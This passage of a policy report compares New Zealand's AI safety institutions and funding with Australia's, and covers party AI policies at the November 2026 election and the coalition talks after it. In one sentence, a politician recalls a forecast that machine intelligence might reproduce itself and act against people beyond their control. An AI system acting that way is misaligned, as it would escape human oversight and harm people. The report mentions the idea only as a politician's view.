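New Zealand's small population explains its shortage of AI safety charities fairly well. A New Zealand version of Good Ancestors, scaled to population, would have had revenue of about A$130,000 in 2023 (695,000 × 5.3 ÷ 28), roughly enough for one employee. A version of the Gradient Institute would have one or two staff. Organizations this small struggle to survive, and ambitious New Zealanders can join larger ones in Australia, Britain or America.

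The same calculation doesn't explain why New Zealand has no AI safety institute. Australia's institute budget, scaled to New Zealand's size, would be about A$1.4 million a year, enough for five or six specialists. They couldn't test many models, but they could take part in joint tests and advise regulators. Singapore spends more on its institute than Australia does. It is richer than New Zealand and more ambitious about technology, but New Zealand could still afford a small institute. The government chose to fund AI research for the economy instead, through a new research platform that could cost NZ$10 million a year, more than Australia spends on its institute even after currency conversion.

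Policy also affects how many advocates there are. Good Ancestors established itself by answering public consultations and parliamentary inquiries, and Australia held several on AI from 2023. Reti's officials consulted only "selected external groups" on the New Zealand strategy. A charity that wanted to argue for safety testing would have had few formal chances to do so. Collins reported that a cross-party group of MPs had met to discuss AI, and that it supported using AI to improve public services. New Zealand also never had a minister who proposed binding rules, as Ed Husic did in Australia, or a publicly known breach like the one at the Medicare portal.

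### AI at the 2026 election

Politicians paid little attention to AI until a few months before the 7 November 2026 election. In July, when Australia announced its Office of AI, Lensen complained that none of New Zealand's major parties had a separate AI policy. Knott argued that the government could easily set up its own office using expertise from new digital and research agencies (Science Media Centre's *Should NZ copy Australia's 'Office of AI'?*). He disclosed that he was in a group applying for the research platform money.

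Labour, the main opposition party, adopted much of the Australian model on 9 September. According to FutureFive's *Labour promises to set up AI regulator, copyright rules if elected* (2026), it promised an Office of AI in the prime minister's department, a senior minister for AI and rules on data centres' use of power and water. It also promised to align standards with Australia, ban sexual deepfakes and work with tribes on Māori data. Its proposed regulator would deal with online safety, and none of the commitments FutureFive listed would require companies to test frontier models. Labour's technology spokesman, Reuben Davidson, thought the current strategy wasn't "fit for purpose" (Otago Daily Times' *Current AI strategy doesn’t give Kiwis the security they deserve*).

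The Greens wanted to ban fully automated decisions in public services that could significantly affect someone's life, and to pause new data centres for a year. Their co-leader, Chlöe Swarbrick, said "existential destruction" by AI wasn't inevitable and attributed such claims to "tech billionaires", according to the Otago Daily Times' *'We don't work for AI'*.

Seymour spoke most directly about losing control of AI. He recalled learning as an engineering student that, by about 2035, machine intelligence might reproduce itself and act against people in ways they couldn't control. He still preferred to follow other countries, but he agreed that somebody in government should be in charge of AI policy, which is close to Labour's idea of an office.

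No bloc won a majority in the final election results on 27 November. The governing parties won 65 of the 130 seats, with 40 for Luxon's National Party, 13 for ACT and 12 for New Zealand First. Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori won 58, according to WAM's *New Zealand election results show no parliamentary majority* (2026). The other seven went to Opportunity, a centrist party new to Parliament, and Luxon needed its support to stay in power. Its leader, Qiulae Wong, had called for the government to lead on AI standards.

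Australia announced its frontier AI regulator three days after New Zealand's election, when New Zealand had only a caretaker government. *Parties to negotiate after no one wins majority in New Zealand election* (2026) explains that a caretaker government can't make significant decisions on its own except in a crisis. It therefore couldn't promise a matching law. Coalition talks could last until Christmas or beyond, and there will be no new AI minister or government bill until they end.

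An AI office looks easiest for the negotiating parties to agree on, since Seymour and Wong both want more leadership on AI and Labour planned to pay for its version from existing budgets. Binding rules for frontier companies are less likely in the near future. If Australia passes its law in 2027, New Zealand could adopt the same reporting duties instead of designing its own, and ministers would have to decide how quickly to act under their "fast follower" approach.
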